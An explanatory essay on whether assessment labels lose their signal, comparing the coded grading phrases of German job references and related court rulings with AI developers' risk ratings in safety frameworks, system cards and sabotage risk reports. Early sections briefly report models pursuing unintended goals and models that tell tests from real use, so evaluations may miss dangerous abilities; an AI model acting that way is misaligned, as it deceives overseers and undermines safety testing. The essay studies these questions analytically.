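# German Job References and AI Safety Reports: Do Assessment Labels Lose Their Signal Once Everyone Can Read Them?

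## What are these two kinds of document, and what does it mean for a label to lose its signal?

German employers and AI developers both write assessments that give an overall verdict in a short stock phrase. An employer in Germany may write that a departing employee did her work "to our full satisfaction" (*zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has called the risk of its models acting on harmful goals of their own "very low". Both phrases sound reassuring to an outsider, but a reader who knows the conventions may interpret them differently.

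The German phrase means, fairly exactly, that the work was average. In *9 AZR 584/13* (2014), a case before the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, a former receptionist at a dental practice wanted a reference stating that she had "always" worked to the practice's full satisfaction. The practice accepted "full satisfaction" but not "always". The judges explained that the phrase without "always" corresponds to the school grade "satisfactory", a 3 on a scale where 1 is best, and that adding the word raises it to "good", a 2. They added that "satisfaction" in a reference refers to how the work compares with what employers normally require of someone in a comparable job, not to how the employer felt about it.

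Anthropic's phrase is harder to place on a scale. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions (those in pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) by the company's models contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. No labour court has settled what this wording means, so readers have to infer the scale from how Anthropic uses it. In August 2026 the company raised its misalignment rating to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This shows that the scale has at least one step above "very low" and that Anthropic is willing to use it, but nobody can work out from the two labels alone how much more danger that step represents.

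The vocabulary of German job references is older than that of AI safety reports, and outsiders learned to read it long ago. This makes it a useful comparison for judging whether such labels remain informative once everyone can decode them.

### The four documents

An *Arbeitszeugnis* is the written reference that a German employer must give a departing employee under section 109 of the Trade Regulation Act. The trade magazine Schifffahrt und Technik (2026) explains that employees can choose between two kinds. A simple reference states what the work was and how long it lasted. A qualified reference also assesses performance and conduct, and it contains the graded phrases. The employer writes the reference, although Saarland University's *Employment reference letter*, a guide for students, notes that employers quite often let employees draft their own. Future employers read it when they select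 staff, and the employee reads it to learn how the old employer judged her. It must be true and, within the limits of the truth, benevolent, so that it does not needlessly obstruct her career. A leaflet from the IHK (2020), the German chamber of commerce, traces the special "reference language" to the tension between these two duties.

An employer cannot escape that tension by printing plain grades. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 262/20* (2021), an electrician had received a table of grades, such as "satisfactory" for wiring, "good" for pace and "very good" for conduct towards superiors. The judges held that this was not a proper qualified reference. A long list of equally ranked criteria does not show a recruiter which ones mattered in the job. The table also looked more precise than it was, because school grades are based on a curriculum and written tests, and these grades were not.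 The employer normally has to write continuous prose about the individual. The same statute forbids wording intended to convey something other than its evident meaning, which fits poorly with a convention under which "full satisfaction" means a 3.

A safety framework is an AI developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They write that most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions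 have begun to turn parts of it into law. Developers write their own frameworks and can revise them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026. Its readers include the staff who apply it and the officials and researchers who want to know what the company has promised.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how that model was tested and what the testers found. The framework, by contrast, sets out in advance what would count as dangerous. The developer's own staff write the card, and customers, journalists, researchers and regulators read it. Some of its typical language describes the evidence more than the danger. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices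 develop biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" describes what the testers failed to exclude and leaves open how large the danger is. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. A clean result in a system card is therefore weaker evidence, however the developer words it.

A risk report is a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from a developer's models as a whole. The October 2025 pilot had four authors. Two other people reviewed it internally, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they wanted only to describe the level of risk they saw, and "safety case" would have suggested they were arguing that they had met a level fixed beforehand. So "very low" in a risk report is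 an estimate of the risk.

The later reports are long (the August 2026 one runs to 186 pages) and cover one threat at a time. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic describes the threat, the models concerned, their use and capabilities, and the company's countermeasures, then gives an "overall assessment of risk". That last part contains the risk rating, a short summary of the level of danger. In its separate sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "Very low but not negligible", almost the same wording as in the pilot.

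GovAI points out that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, though there is some outside checking. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to its framework. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development, with access to some non-public material, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of "very low" risk. This finding concerns Anthropic's argument, so the risk may still be very low. A recruiter usually can't check an Arbeitszeugnis this thoroughly, because she can't see the former employer's files.

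### Signal and common knowledge

The signal of a label is how much it changes a well-informed reader's estimate of the thing it describes. A well-informed reader knows how writers actually use the label, including any habit of exaggeration. Suppose a recruiter expects an average candidate and still does after reading a warm phrase, because every reference contains that phrase. The phrase carries no signal for her.

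A document can contain a lot of information even when its summary word conveys little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called the August report "a moderately positive update overall", meaning that it improved his estimate somewhat. He credited the amount of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose, on the condition that the company hadn't silently left out the worst. A reader who saw only the word "low" and skipped the 186 pages would have had none of that information.

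Signal is also much easier to measure for references than for risk ratings. A researcher could in principle compare the grades in a large number of references with how people perform in their next jobs. Anthropic had published only two full Risk Reports by August 2026, and the absence of a catastrophe is compatible with a risk that is "very low", "low" or much higher. A rougher but practical test for AI labels is whether the wording changes when the evidence in and around the document changes.

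A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which is a stronger condition than being widely known. For example, at first only personnel departments know that the German phrase for "full satisfaction" means a 3. Then the employee buys a guide and learns it too, but her employer assumes that she hasn't. Later the employer realises that she can read the code, and expects a complaint if he writes the phrase. Later still, she knows that he expects a complaint and can bargain accordingly. The phrase means the same thing throughout, but what each side can count on the other to understand changes.

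Publishing the key to a code does not by itself produce common knowledge, because the key may be wrong and the public may learn a code that the profession does not use. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 386/10* (2011), a former employee objected to a sentence saying that his employer had "come to know" him as a very interested and highly motivated colleague. He argued that "come to know" (*kennen gelernt*) secretly denies whatever quality follows it. One chamber of a regional labour court had taken that view, and he could cite a passage in the legal literature and four places on the internet that repeated it. The judges saw no empirical evidence that readers of references understood the phrase that way, and they objected that the so-called translation lists mostly take examples out of context. They added that readers of references are a large group without a uniform understanding of the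 language, so the standard has to be how an impartial employer who knows the trade would understand the reference.

### Four ways for a label to lose signal

A label loses its signal when the same words come to mean something else. If the employee in the 2011 case had been right, "come to know him as highly motivated" would be an example, because a phrase of praise would have become a criticism.

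In compression, by contrast, the labels keep their meaning, but nearly all cases receive the same one or two. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) says German employers commonly give almost every employee at least a "good", regardless of performance.

A label has a moved criterion when someone changes the requirements for earning it but keeps its name. An AI developer would do this if it kept the term "High capability" but required a higher test score for it than the year before.

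Loss of consequence means that the label no longer affects what anyone does. This would happen, for example, if a developer promised extra safeguards for any model labeled "High capability" and then applied the label without adding them.

This last kind fits the definition of signal a little awkwardly, because a label without consequences might still be accurate and informative. But when nothing depends on a label, its writer has less reason to take care over it and its readers have less reason to check it. Consequences also create a motive to distort the label, for example when an employee wants a better reference, so more consequence does not always mean more signal.

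These four changes need different evidence. Finding a change of meaning requires looking at how readers understand the words, while compression shows up in a count of how often writers use each label. Detecting a moved criterion requires comparing successive versions of the definition, and detecting a loss of consequence requires tracking what happened after the label was applied. A long run of identical "low" ratings is consistent with any of the four, and also with a risk that really has stayed low.

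### An invented example with 100 employees

This invented example shows how much information labels lose through compression. Of 100 departing employees, 20 are excellent, 30 good, 30 average and 20 weak. Under honest grading, each group has its own label. Employers then become generous and raise all the average employees and half of the weak ones to "good".

| Label | Who receives it under honest grading | Who receives it after the change |
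|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20 excellent | 20 excellent |
| Good | 30 good | 30 good, 30 average, 10 weak |
| Average | 30 average | nobody |
| Weak | 20 weak | 10 weak |

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Before reading anything, a recruiter is uncertain which of the four types an employee is. Each type adds to that uncertainty its share multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. The two groups of 20 contribute about 0.93 bits together, and the two groups of 30 contribute about 1.04. An honest label removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries the sum, about 1.97 bits.

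After the change, a recruiter can still be certain of an employee's quality from "excellent" or "weak", but not from "good". That label now covers 70 people, of whom 43% are good, 43% average and 14% weak, which leaves the recruiter with about 1.45 bits of uncertainty. Since 70 of the 100 references contain that label, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 1.45, or about 1.01 bits. The labels now carry 1.97 − 1.01, or about 0.96 bits, so slightly more than half of the information has been lost.

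The loss varies greatly by label. A recruiter who reads "good" gains only about 0.37 bits, and her estimate of the chance that the candidate is weak drops from 20% to 14%. If she reads "excellent" or "weak", she gains about 2.32 bits, as much as before.

This assumes that the recruiter knows how generous employers have become. A recruiter who still took "good" at face value would be wrong about 40 of the 70 people given that label.

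A change of meaning has a different effect in the same setting. If every employer swapped the words "good" and "average" and every recruiter knew it, the labels would still carry 1.97 bits. If only half of the employers swapped them, and recruiters could not tell which half, each of the 60 references that use those words would leave one bit of doubt, and the information would fall to about 1.37 bits. This loss comes from readers not knowing which usage they are reading, so it should shrink as they find out. Learning the employers' habits does not undo compression, because the recruiter in the first case already knows everything about those habits and still can't tell the 70 apart.

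In the compressed case, 90 of the 100 employees have a "good" or better, slightly more than the 86.6% in a sample of real references that the Bundesarbeitsgericht discussed in its 2014 judgment. The judges quoted two legal writers, Düwell and Dahl, who had concluded from that figure that nobody could learn about an employee's actual ability from a reference any more. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because the loss also depends on how employers award the top two grades. If they award them without regard to performance, the information falls to nearly nothing. If they keep "excellent" for excellent people, as in the invented case, about half of it remains. The low label, which 10 people now have instead of 20, still identifies a weak employee with certainty.

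## How did the German reference code work, and how secret was it?

The code grew out of the law on references. Since January 2003, section 109 of the Trade Regulation Act (*Gewerbeordnung*, or GewO) has given all employees the same right to a reference. Groß's diploma thesis *Das Arbeitszeugnis* (2009/10) explains that the section replaced separate rules for commercial and industrial employees but changed little of substance, so older court judgments still count. The right doesn't depend on long service. A court once granted it to someone who had worked for only two days, according to *Arbeitszeugnisse ausstellen und beurteilen* (2025), a guide for members of the Bavarian business association vbw.

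The statute requires a reference to be clear and comprehensible but doesn't say how kind the employer should be, so the courts had to work out how to reconcile truth with benevolence. In its 2014 judgment on the dental receptionist, the Bundesarbeitsgericht called truth the governing principle of the law on references. It quoted the draft of section 109 on new employers' legitimate interest in accurate information about an applicant. An employer may therefore mention that someone failed an exam, but must leave out suspicions and any incidents that weren't typical of the employee.

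Employers take a legal risk if a reference is too harsh or too kind. An employee who thinks the reference is unfair can sue for a correction. vbw warns that the employer may be liable for praise that has no basis in fact. Praise can also bind the employer in a dispute with the employee. In a 1972 case that the Bundesarbeitsgericht cited in its 2011 judgment, an employer had described a man as hard-working, honest and conscientious. The judges held the employer to this description, so it could not make him pay for a stock shortfall that it had already discovered.

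Polite phrases with agreed grades gave the employee a text she could show to anyone without embarrassment, while still giving a ranking to recruiters who knew the phrases. vbw partly blames the judges. It argues that their decisions in practice force employers to use the standard phrases, and so to gloss over weaknesses, even though no scale is legally binding.

### The satisfaction scale

The overall verdict on performance usually begins "She completed the tasks assigned to her" and continues with one of the phrases below. The grades follow vbw's guide, with the matching German school grade in brackets.

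| German phrase | Literal English | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| *stets zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit* | always to our fullest satisfaction | very good (1) |
| *stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit* | always to our full satisfaction | good (2) |
| *zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit* | to our full satisfaction | average (3) |
| *zu unserer Zufriedenheit* | to our satisfaction | below average, still adequate (4) |
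| *im Großen und Ganzen zu unserer Zufriedenheit* | by and large to our satisfaction | poor (5) |
| *hat sich bemüht, … zu unserer Zufriedenheit zu erledigen* | endeavoured to complete … to our satisfaction | wholly inadequate (6) |

Some legal handbooks count six steps and others five. The Bundesarbeitsgericht has worked with five, ending at "poor".

The grade depends mostly on two words added to the phrase "to our satisfaction". The phrase alone is a 4, and adding either "full" or "always" raises it to a 3. Universität Hohenheim's *Zeugnissprache*, a handout on the language of references, lists "always to our satisfaction" as "satisfactory", and the Bundesarbeitsgericht treats it as equivalent to "to our full satisfaction". "Always to our full satisfaction" is a 2, and "always to our fullest satisfaction" is a 1. "Fullest" makes little sense in ordinary German, because something full can't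 become fuller. For grades worse than a 4, the employer limits the satisfaction with words such as "by and large", or says only that the employee tried.

The judges explained in 2014 that "always" describes steadier work than an employer could normally expect, and that an employee can earn it even if she has made some mistakes.

"To our full satisfaction" signals average work, although many people believe it marks a weak employee. The Bundesarbeitsgericht called the phrase average and compared it with the school grade "satisfactory", which Germany's education ministers defined in 1968 as work that generally meets the requirements. Some readers place it slightly above the middle, as a "good satisfactory". The first phrase down the scale that signals below-average work is "to our satisfaction", without "full" or "always". A recruiter may still prefer other candidates to someone with a 3, because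 employers give so many 1s and 2s, the higher grades.

The scale is less settled for conduct than for performance. vbw says no code for conduct is generally recognised, but it offers a rough guide in which "always exemplary" is very good, "impeccable" is satisfactory and "gave no cause for complaint" is poor. Employees still go to court over single words. In a 2015 case published by the Bavarian labour courts (Arbeitsgerichtsbarkeit Bayern), a judge in Regensburg ordered an employer to write that a man's conduct towards superiors and colleagues had been "always impeccable", which is a 2 on vbw's list.

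### Omissions, word order and the closing line

Employers can also criticise someone by leaving out a statement that readers expect. The standard example is a cashier whose reference doesn't mention honesty. Nobody would miss the word in a software developer's reference, but an employer who trusted a cashier would normally say so. According to vbw, a reference that praises someone's conduct towards colleagues but doesn't mention superiors suggests trouble with superiors. If it doesn't mention conduct at all, readers will suspect serious problems with both.

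Word order is a weaker clue. Employers usually name superiors before colleagues, and many readers take "his conduct towards colleagues and superiors was impeccable" to mean that he got on better with his colleagues than with his superiors. But vbw reports that some judges think the right order depends on the job, and that some legal writers would put customers first for an employee who deals with them. A recruiter therefore can't be sure whether the employer meant anything by an unusual order.

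Praise for trivial things draws attention to what is missing. If a reference praises a sales manager for being punctual and keeping tidy files but doesn't mention sales, a recruiter will probably conclude that there was nothing good to say about the manager's sales.

"Endeavoured to" (*hat sich bemüht*) is the best-known phrase in the code. In 1960 the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, ruled that it expresses reproach if the reference doesn't go on to mention any success. An employer could therefore write, without implying reproach, that someone endeavoured to win new customers and won forty.

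Some devices undercut a good grade. sbz-monteur (2001), a trade magazine for plumbing and heating fitters, gave the example of an employer who "gladly confirms" that a man always worked to its fullest satisfaction. The magazine explained that this wording implies the man asked for the confirmation, which devalues the top grade. It also warned that "not insignificant" increases in sales aren't significant ones, and that a very short reference for a long-serving employee leaves a bad impression even if every sentence is positive.

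Many references end by thanking the employee, regretting her departure and wishing her well. If the regret is missing, a reader may suspect that the employer was glad to see her go. In 2012 the Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected a former employee's demand for a closing sentence thanking him for the long years of working together and wishing him well in his private and professional future, because the law doesn't oblige employers to express personal feelings. According to the court's press release, *Arbeitszeugnis* (2012), an employee who dislikes the closing line can only demand a reference without it. A warm closing line might therefore be better evidence of the employer's opinion than the grade, since an employee can sue for a better grade but not for a warmer closing line. It still isn't strong evidence, because the two sides can negotiate the line as part of a settlement.

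Even the dates in a reference can suggest a conflict between employer and employee. According to vbw, if a job ended on neither the 15th nor the last day of a month, a reader can infer that the employer dismissed the employee without notice. A reference dated long after the employee left suggests a legal dispute, so employees can demand an earlier date if the delay wasn't their fault. Since January 2025 employers have been able to issue references electronically if the employee agrees, but the required digital signature includes the time of signing, so a backdated reference must still be signed on paper.

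### Which messages does the law forbid?

Section 109(2) bans hidden messages in a reference's appearance as well as its wording. vbw's examples include ticks and strokes that supposedly indicate an employee's politics or union membership. Quotation marks can also break the rule. Putting them around a man's job title, such as "personnel manager", may suggest that he liked the title but didn't do the job.

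One court rejected a signature made up of lines going up and down over an area 14.5 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, because the employer hadn't shown that this was its usual signature and readers might have thought that the signer was disowning the reference. Courts have been less receptive to other suspicions. Some people believed that a folded reference meant the employer had banned the employee from the premises, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht allows folding as long as the creases don't show up on copies. In 2019 a regional labour court in Nuremberg found nothing wrong with punched holes. vbw says nobody can tell how common secret signs are, and suspects that readers wouldn't agree on what they mean.

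The Bundesarbeitsgericht interprets a reference as an impartial employer who knows the trade would, regardless of the writer's private intention. The court explained in 2011 that if the writer uses a rating system customary in working life, this reader should interpret the phrases according to that custom. To such a reader, the evident meaning of "to our satisfaction" is a below-average grade. The satisfaction scale therefore does not appear to breach section 109(2), even though its phrases seem to say something other than their literal meaning.

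The judges' reasoning seems to imply that the scale is lawful partly because it is well known, though they don't say so. If only a few personnel managers understood "to our satisfaction" as a 4, the phrase would be a hidden message. But a reference is also supposed to tell the employee how her employer judged her, and she may know less about the custom than the imagined employer does.

The 2011 dispute over "come to know" shows how the test works. The employee had worked in a company's SAP Competence Center, a unit for business software, from April 2004 until the company laid him off in February 2007. He originally asked for several changes to his reference and lost in both lower courts. By the time the case reached the Bundesarbeitsgericht, he wanted only one change. He asked for the reference to say that he "was" a very interested and highly motivated employee, not that the company had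 "come to know" him as one.

He lost again, partly because the surrounding text was favorable. The same sentence credited him with very high commitment, the next one said he was always ready to work longer hours, and the overall verdict was "always to our full satisfaction", a grade of 2. It would be odd for a company to give that grade to someone it secretly considered uninterested and unmotivated. The judges added that in everyday German, "come to know" only stresses that the speaker has first-hand experience. The employee also had to show that employers used the phrase as a code, and his few citations weren't enough.

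The negative reading can be traced to two judgments by a chamber of the regional labour court in Hamm in March and April 2000. One phrase the chamber criticised described an employee as *umgänglich* (easy to get along with). The Federal Labour Court (*Bundesarbeitsgericht*) suggested that any irony in that phrase could just as well come from *umgänglich*. The translation lists took most of their examples from judgments, so the public probably learned this supposed secret of personnel departments through the courts.

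### When did outsiders learn to read the code?

At least part of the code was on record by 1960, when the Bundesarbeitsgericht explained that "endeavoured" implied a reproach. The ruling is in the court's official collection of decisions, so the meaning wasn't known only to personnel offices. Any lawyer or union adviser could look it up, though few employees would have done so.

Guides for people who write references existed by the mid-1970s. The second edition of *Das Zeugnis im Arbeitsrecht* (Dietz, 1976) offered sample references and help with wording in 36 pages, and a third edition followed two years later (Dietz, 1978). Haufe published the booklet in a series called "customer service", which suggests that it was meant more for the firm's business customers than for employees. Employees could presumably buy it too, but a book of sample phrases doesn't necessarily explain which grade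 each phrase stands for.

Linguists began studying the subject in the same years. Gunter Presch and Klaus Gloy published a study of coded phrases in references in 1976. Presch's *Arbeitszeugnisse* (1980) examined how such phrases arose, changed and functioned. He argued that coding makes the language of references ambiguous and gives ordinary words specialised meanings, and he explained this as an expression of social conflict. That explanation fits a code that employers understood better than employees did. His 1991 paper, *Arbeitszeugnisse*, analysed the difficulties of both reading and writing references.

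An empirical study of references by Arnulf Weuster and his co-author Scheer later gave the scale a firmer basis, and in 2003 the Bundesarbeitsgericht relied on the study to establish what the satisfaction phrases meant. Their handbook of ready-made phrases had reached its 12th edition by the time of the 2011 judgment, and another handbook that the judges cited in 2014 was in its 20th. Explanations of the scale had also spread well beyond lawyers and personnel managers, as the plumbing magazine's article of September 2001 shows, so by then the scale could hardly be called a secret.

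The evidence that the code was once secret is weaker. The best test would be a survey from the 1950s or 1960s that asked employees what the phrases meant, but the usual account relies on indirect evidence, such as the linguists' description of the phrases as coded. Even so, employees probably once understood the phrases less well than personnel managers did, because managers read references all the time and most employees rarely saw any but their own.

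Complete secrecy was never very plausible, because a reference has to make sense to a recruiter at another company who has never met the writer. Large firms, small workshops and dental practices all write references, so they all need to learn the phrases somewhere, and employees can learn them from the same sources. Before the 1970s, the scale was probably obscure rather than secret.

Popular guides also spread codes that employers may never have used. According to a list in the trade magazine IKZ, a reference that says an employee's sociable manner improved the working atmosphere means that the employee has an alcohol problem, and one that says she completed all tasks "in her own and the company's interest" means that she stole company property. Universität Graz's *Arbeitszeugnisse verfassen und bewerten*, an Austrian careers handout, says that the "legendary" codes no longer occur in reputable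 companies, but it still translates "showed understanding for his work" as meaning that he achieved nothing at all.

The career advisers Püttjer and Schnierda are more careful in *Geheimcode Arbeitszeugnis*. They print 200 phrases with their alleged translations and mark several "never", apparently meaning that these don't occur as codes in real references. One of these praises someone's great commitment to the interests of colleagues, which supposedly reveals that the person sat on the works council, the body that represents a company's employees.

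## Did German references lose their meaning because the code became public?

By 2001 at the latest, a German employee could learn the satisfaction scale from a plumbing magazine. Ten years later, the legal writers Düwell and Dahl discussed a sample in which 86.6% of references were good or very good. The phrases kept their place on the scale, but employers came to use mostly the top two. Employees' ability to read their grades is probably one reason among several, so the evidence only partly supports the idea that references lost their meaning because employees had learned to read them.

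### What the 802 references show

The 86.6% figure comes from a study at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). In its 2014 judgment on the dental receptionist, the Bundesarbeitsgericht described the sample as 802 anonymised references, one per person. The people worked for the temporary-work agency Manpower, and their previous employers had written the references. Office and administrative jobs accounted for 47.6% of the references, customer service and sales for 17.1%, manual trades for 16.2% and technical work for 9.5%. Only 1.6%, about 13 references, came from health care.

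If these were a random sample of all German references, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points. But they all belonged to people at one agency, whose references may be better or worse than other people's. The sample probably also misses some bad references, because employees can keep a bad grade from being counted. *Grundlagen der Zeugniserstellung*, a handbook chapter on writing references, says an employee can leave a negative reference out of her applications or ask for a simple reference, which contains no grade, although the chapter considers both options problematic.

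The figure also can't show that grades rose, as the term "grade inflation" implies, because the study measured them only once. The court mentioned a second study, by the consultancy Personalmanagement Services, but neither the lower court nor the article it relied on explained which industries those references came from. Showing a rise would require comparable counts from, say, 1980 and 2010. Without them, the high grades could be recent or almost as old as the scale. In 2023, the law firm Taylor Wessing remarked that nearly everyone gets at least a "good", which suggests that grades haven't come down since the study, but a firm's impression is much weaker evidence than a count.

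It seems unlikely that 86.6% of these people were simply good at their jobs. The scale measures work against requirements, so most employees could in principle exceed them, but employers would then presumably start to expect more. Personnel managers don't seem to believe the grades either. According to Düwell and Dahl, they admit to habitually writing "courtesy references", and Sende, Galais and Dahl called the results *Kuschelnoten*, or "cuddle grades", in a 2011 article.

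### The receptionist who wanted a "good"

In the 2014 case, judges had to decide whether all these high grades had changed what a grade means. The woman had worked at the dental practice from July 2010 until her resignation took effect at the end of June 2011. She made appointments, kept patient files, wrote invoices, drew up staff rosters and helped with quality management. She argued that she deserved a 2 because her work had been flawless and she had introduced several improvements. The practice replied that she had made many mistakes.

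The outcome depended on the burden of proof. The law firm Heuking's *Appraisal of performance in references* (2015) explains that German courts start from a grade of 3, or average. An employer must prove that the work was below average to give a 4 or 5, and an employee must prove that it was above average to get a 2 or 1.

The Berlin labour court in October 2012 and the regional labour court in March 2013 raised the starting point to a 2. They relied on the 86.6% figure and reasoned that "good" had become the normal grade. According to Mareck (2014), in *Arbeitswelt 2.0*, the regional judges saw no reason why an employee should have to show that her employer had wrongly placed her among the weakest 13.4%. In their view, the employer had to justify the 3.

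The Bundesarbeitsgericht overturned that decision in November 2014. The judges said that employees have a right to a reference that matches their performance, and that the most common grade in an industry doesn't directly affect the burden of proof. They accepted that empirical research can help establish what a phrase means. But the receptionist hadn't claimed that "always to our full satisfaction" now stood for a 3, and the legal handbooks contained no sign of such a change. Nor had employers added a grade above "always to our fullest satisfaction", which would have pushed "full satisfaction" into the lower half of the scale. The judges thought the wording such a grade might use, *allervollste* ("fullest of all") satisfaction, would offend anyone's feeling for the language.

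They also thought the sample was useless for this dispute. About 13 references had to represent a sector that employed 5.2 million people at the end of 2012, roughly one in eight workers in Germany. With 13 references, each one changes the percentage by almost eight points.

The receptionist's argument would have failed even with better data. A reference that grades work higher than it deserved is untrue and therefore unlawful, and the judges saw no duty to join in an unlawful practice. They added that inflating grades would be unfair to employees who had earned a "good".

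The judges did not decide whether she deserved a 3. They sent the case back so that the regional court could examine her evidence, and noted that the practice had paid her a bonus on top of her contractual salary, which could suggest that it had once thought her work deserved special recognition.

The two sets of judges used "average" in different senses. The federal judges called a 3 average because it describes work that meets the usual requirements, while the Berlin judges meant the grade that most people get. A recruiter needs to know both. She can correctly read "to our full satisfaction" as describing acceptable work, and also know that it would put a candidate among the bottom 107 or so of 802 in the Erlangen-Nuremberg sample. She'll probably think less of the candidate as a result, but the phrase still means a 3, so the grades have been compressed without changing their meaning.

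If the Berlin courts had prevailed, the compression of grades might have changed their meaning. Employers would have had to defend every 3 in court, so they would probably have given fewer. A later court could then have cited the even higher share of 1s and 2s and moved the starting point again. The federal judges prevented this by tying the grades to the requirements of the job rather than to how often employers award them.

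### Why are the grades so high?

Public knowledge of the code can't be the whole explanation, because grades also bunch together where there was never a secret code. Gaens (2015), in *Noteninflation an deutschen Hochschulen*, describes how university students with good results keep getting good grades while weaker students start getting them too, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Gaens contrasts this with a currency, which can lose value indefinitely. Grades have a fixed top, so once the best students have reached it, the others can only catch up.

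American letters of recommendation don't use the German satisfaction scale, but they have a similar problem. The handbook chapter *Grundlagen der Zeugniserstellung* cites several studies which found that even mild criticism is rare in these letters, although nobody is obliged to write them. Writers seem to dislike criticising people they have worked with. The chapter also mentions separate studies in which people wrote longer letters for candidates they liked, and in which writers with a positive outlook on life wrote more favourable letters. German managers may well have the same inclinations, whether or not their employees understand the code.

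The German code is also less public than the number of guides suggests, and decades after the guides appeared, even some of the people who write references for a living were still misreading them. In FAU's *Expertenstudie zur Reliabilität und Validität von Arbeitszeugnissen* (November 2014 to April 2015), researchers asked people to translate reference phrases into grades. Practitioners with experience of references but no training agreed with one another less than students who had taken a training course. *Darstellung von Personenmerkmalen in qualifizierten Arbeitszeugnissen* (Döring, 2022), a bachelor's thesis based on the German literature, repeats a handbook's warning that many writers and employees don't realise the phrases are coded.

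Knowledge of the code could still raise grades indirectly. An employee who takes "to our satisfaction" as praise has no reason to complain, but one who knows that it means a 4 can demand a better grade and go to court if she doesn't get it. An employer who expects this can avoid the dispute by giving her a 2 in the first place. Personnel managers gave Düwell and Dahl a similar explanation, saying that they increasingly shied away from the cost and effort of a lawsuit. That explanation is also more flattering to them than admitting that they dislike giving bad news.

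#### How much do lawsuits explain?

Disputes over references are common enough for employers to worry about. Haufe's *Digitale Zeugniserstellung* (2023) surveyed 410 people at German companies with more than 250 employees. A quarter worked in personnel, a quarter were managers and half were other employees. Haufe reports that 35% of companies had ended up in court over a reference, compared with 26% in a nearly identical survey in 2015. However, Haufe sells software for writing references and advertises it in the same document as a way to reduce lawsuits, so it has an interest in making them look frequent.

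The 35% is also a share of companies, so it overstates the risk of any single reference. Personnel staff in the survey estimated that their companies wrote an average of 41 references a month, or nearly 500 a year. A company with one lawsuit in several hundred references would count towards the 35%. Yet even a small risk may make an employer generous, because an honest 3 mainly benefits other companies considering the person.

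Employees were disputing their references before the guides of the mid-1970s. The IHK lists a 1966 ruling in which the regional labour court in Hamm barred an outside lawyer from issuing a reference on the lawyer's own letterhead. Readers might have suspected that the employee had gone to court or at least hired a lawyer to get it, and the judges evidently assumed they would trust it less. The guides therefore probably didn't start the disputes, although they may have made them more common.

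The burden of proof helps explain why employers avoid 4s and 5s, but not why they give so many 2s and 1s. To defend a 4 or 5, an employer would have to prove that the work was poor. A 3 requires no proof from the employer, and an employee who wants a 2 or 1 has to prove that the work deserved it. If this rule were the main cause, most references would be 3s, yet in the Erlangen-Nuremberg sample most were 2s and 1s. Employers either don't know the rule well or want to avoid even the lawsuits they would probably win.

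#### Grades as payment, and employees as authors

A better grade costs an employer almost nothing and may be worth a lot to the employee, so it is useful in a settlement. Mareck describes a man who had worked for a company for 11 years and had just returned from a long illness when it gave him notice and an agreement to sign. He gave up his right to challenge the dismissal, and in return he got only the promise of a reference that rated his performance and conduct "good". When he tried to get out of the agreement, the regional labour court in Lower Saxony upheld it in March 2014. The judges considered the "good" a real concession, because without the agreement he would have had to prove that he deserved it. The Bundesarbeitsgericht overturned this ruling in 2015 because it didn't regard a better grade as adequate compensation for giving up the right to challenge the dismissal.

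Whatever its legal outcome, the deal shows that a "good" can end up in a reference for reasons unrelated to the work. The man had to know what a "good" was worth, and the deal made sense only because he couldn't count on getting one otherwise. Under the Berlin courts' rule, he could normally have had one without giving the company anything in return.

Settlements can't account for every high grade, since many people resign, as both the receptionist and the electrician from the 2021 case did. But Mareck, the director of a labour court, advises both sides to agree on the full text of the reference when they settle. When they do, the recruiter reads the reference without knowing that it was negotiated.

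Sometimes employees write their own references. *Grundlagen der Zeugniserstellung* says that some employers allow this to avoid arguments and later corrections, and that supervisors who have to write references on their own often resort to it too. According to the chapter, a reference is useful for selecting staff only if the reader can trust that somebody else made the assessment. But it also advises employees to show their draft to an expert, because those who don't know the code may accidentally give themselves a bad reference.

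Employees also influence many other references. In Haufe's survey, 51% of managers said that agreeing the wording with the employee was part of their job. According to the handbook chapter, contradictions in a reference often come from such negotiations, when the employee missed a hidden criticism or got only some of the sentences changed.

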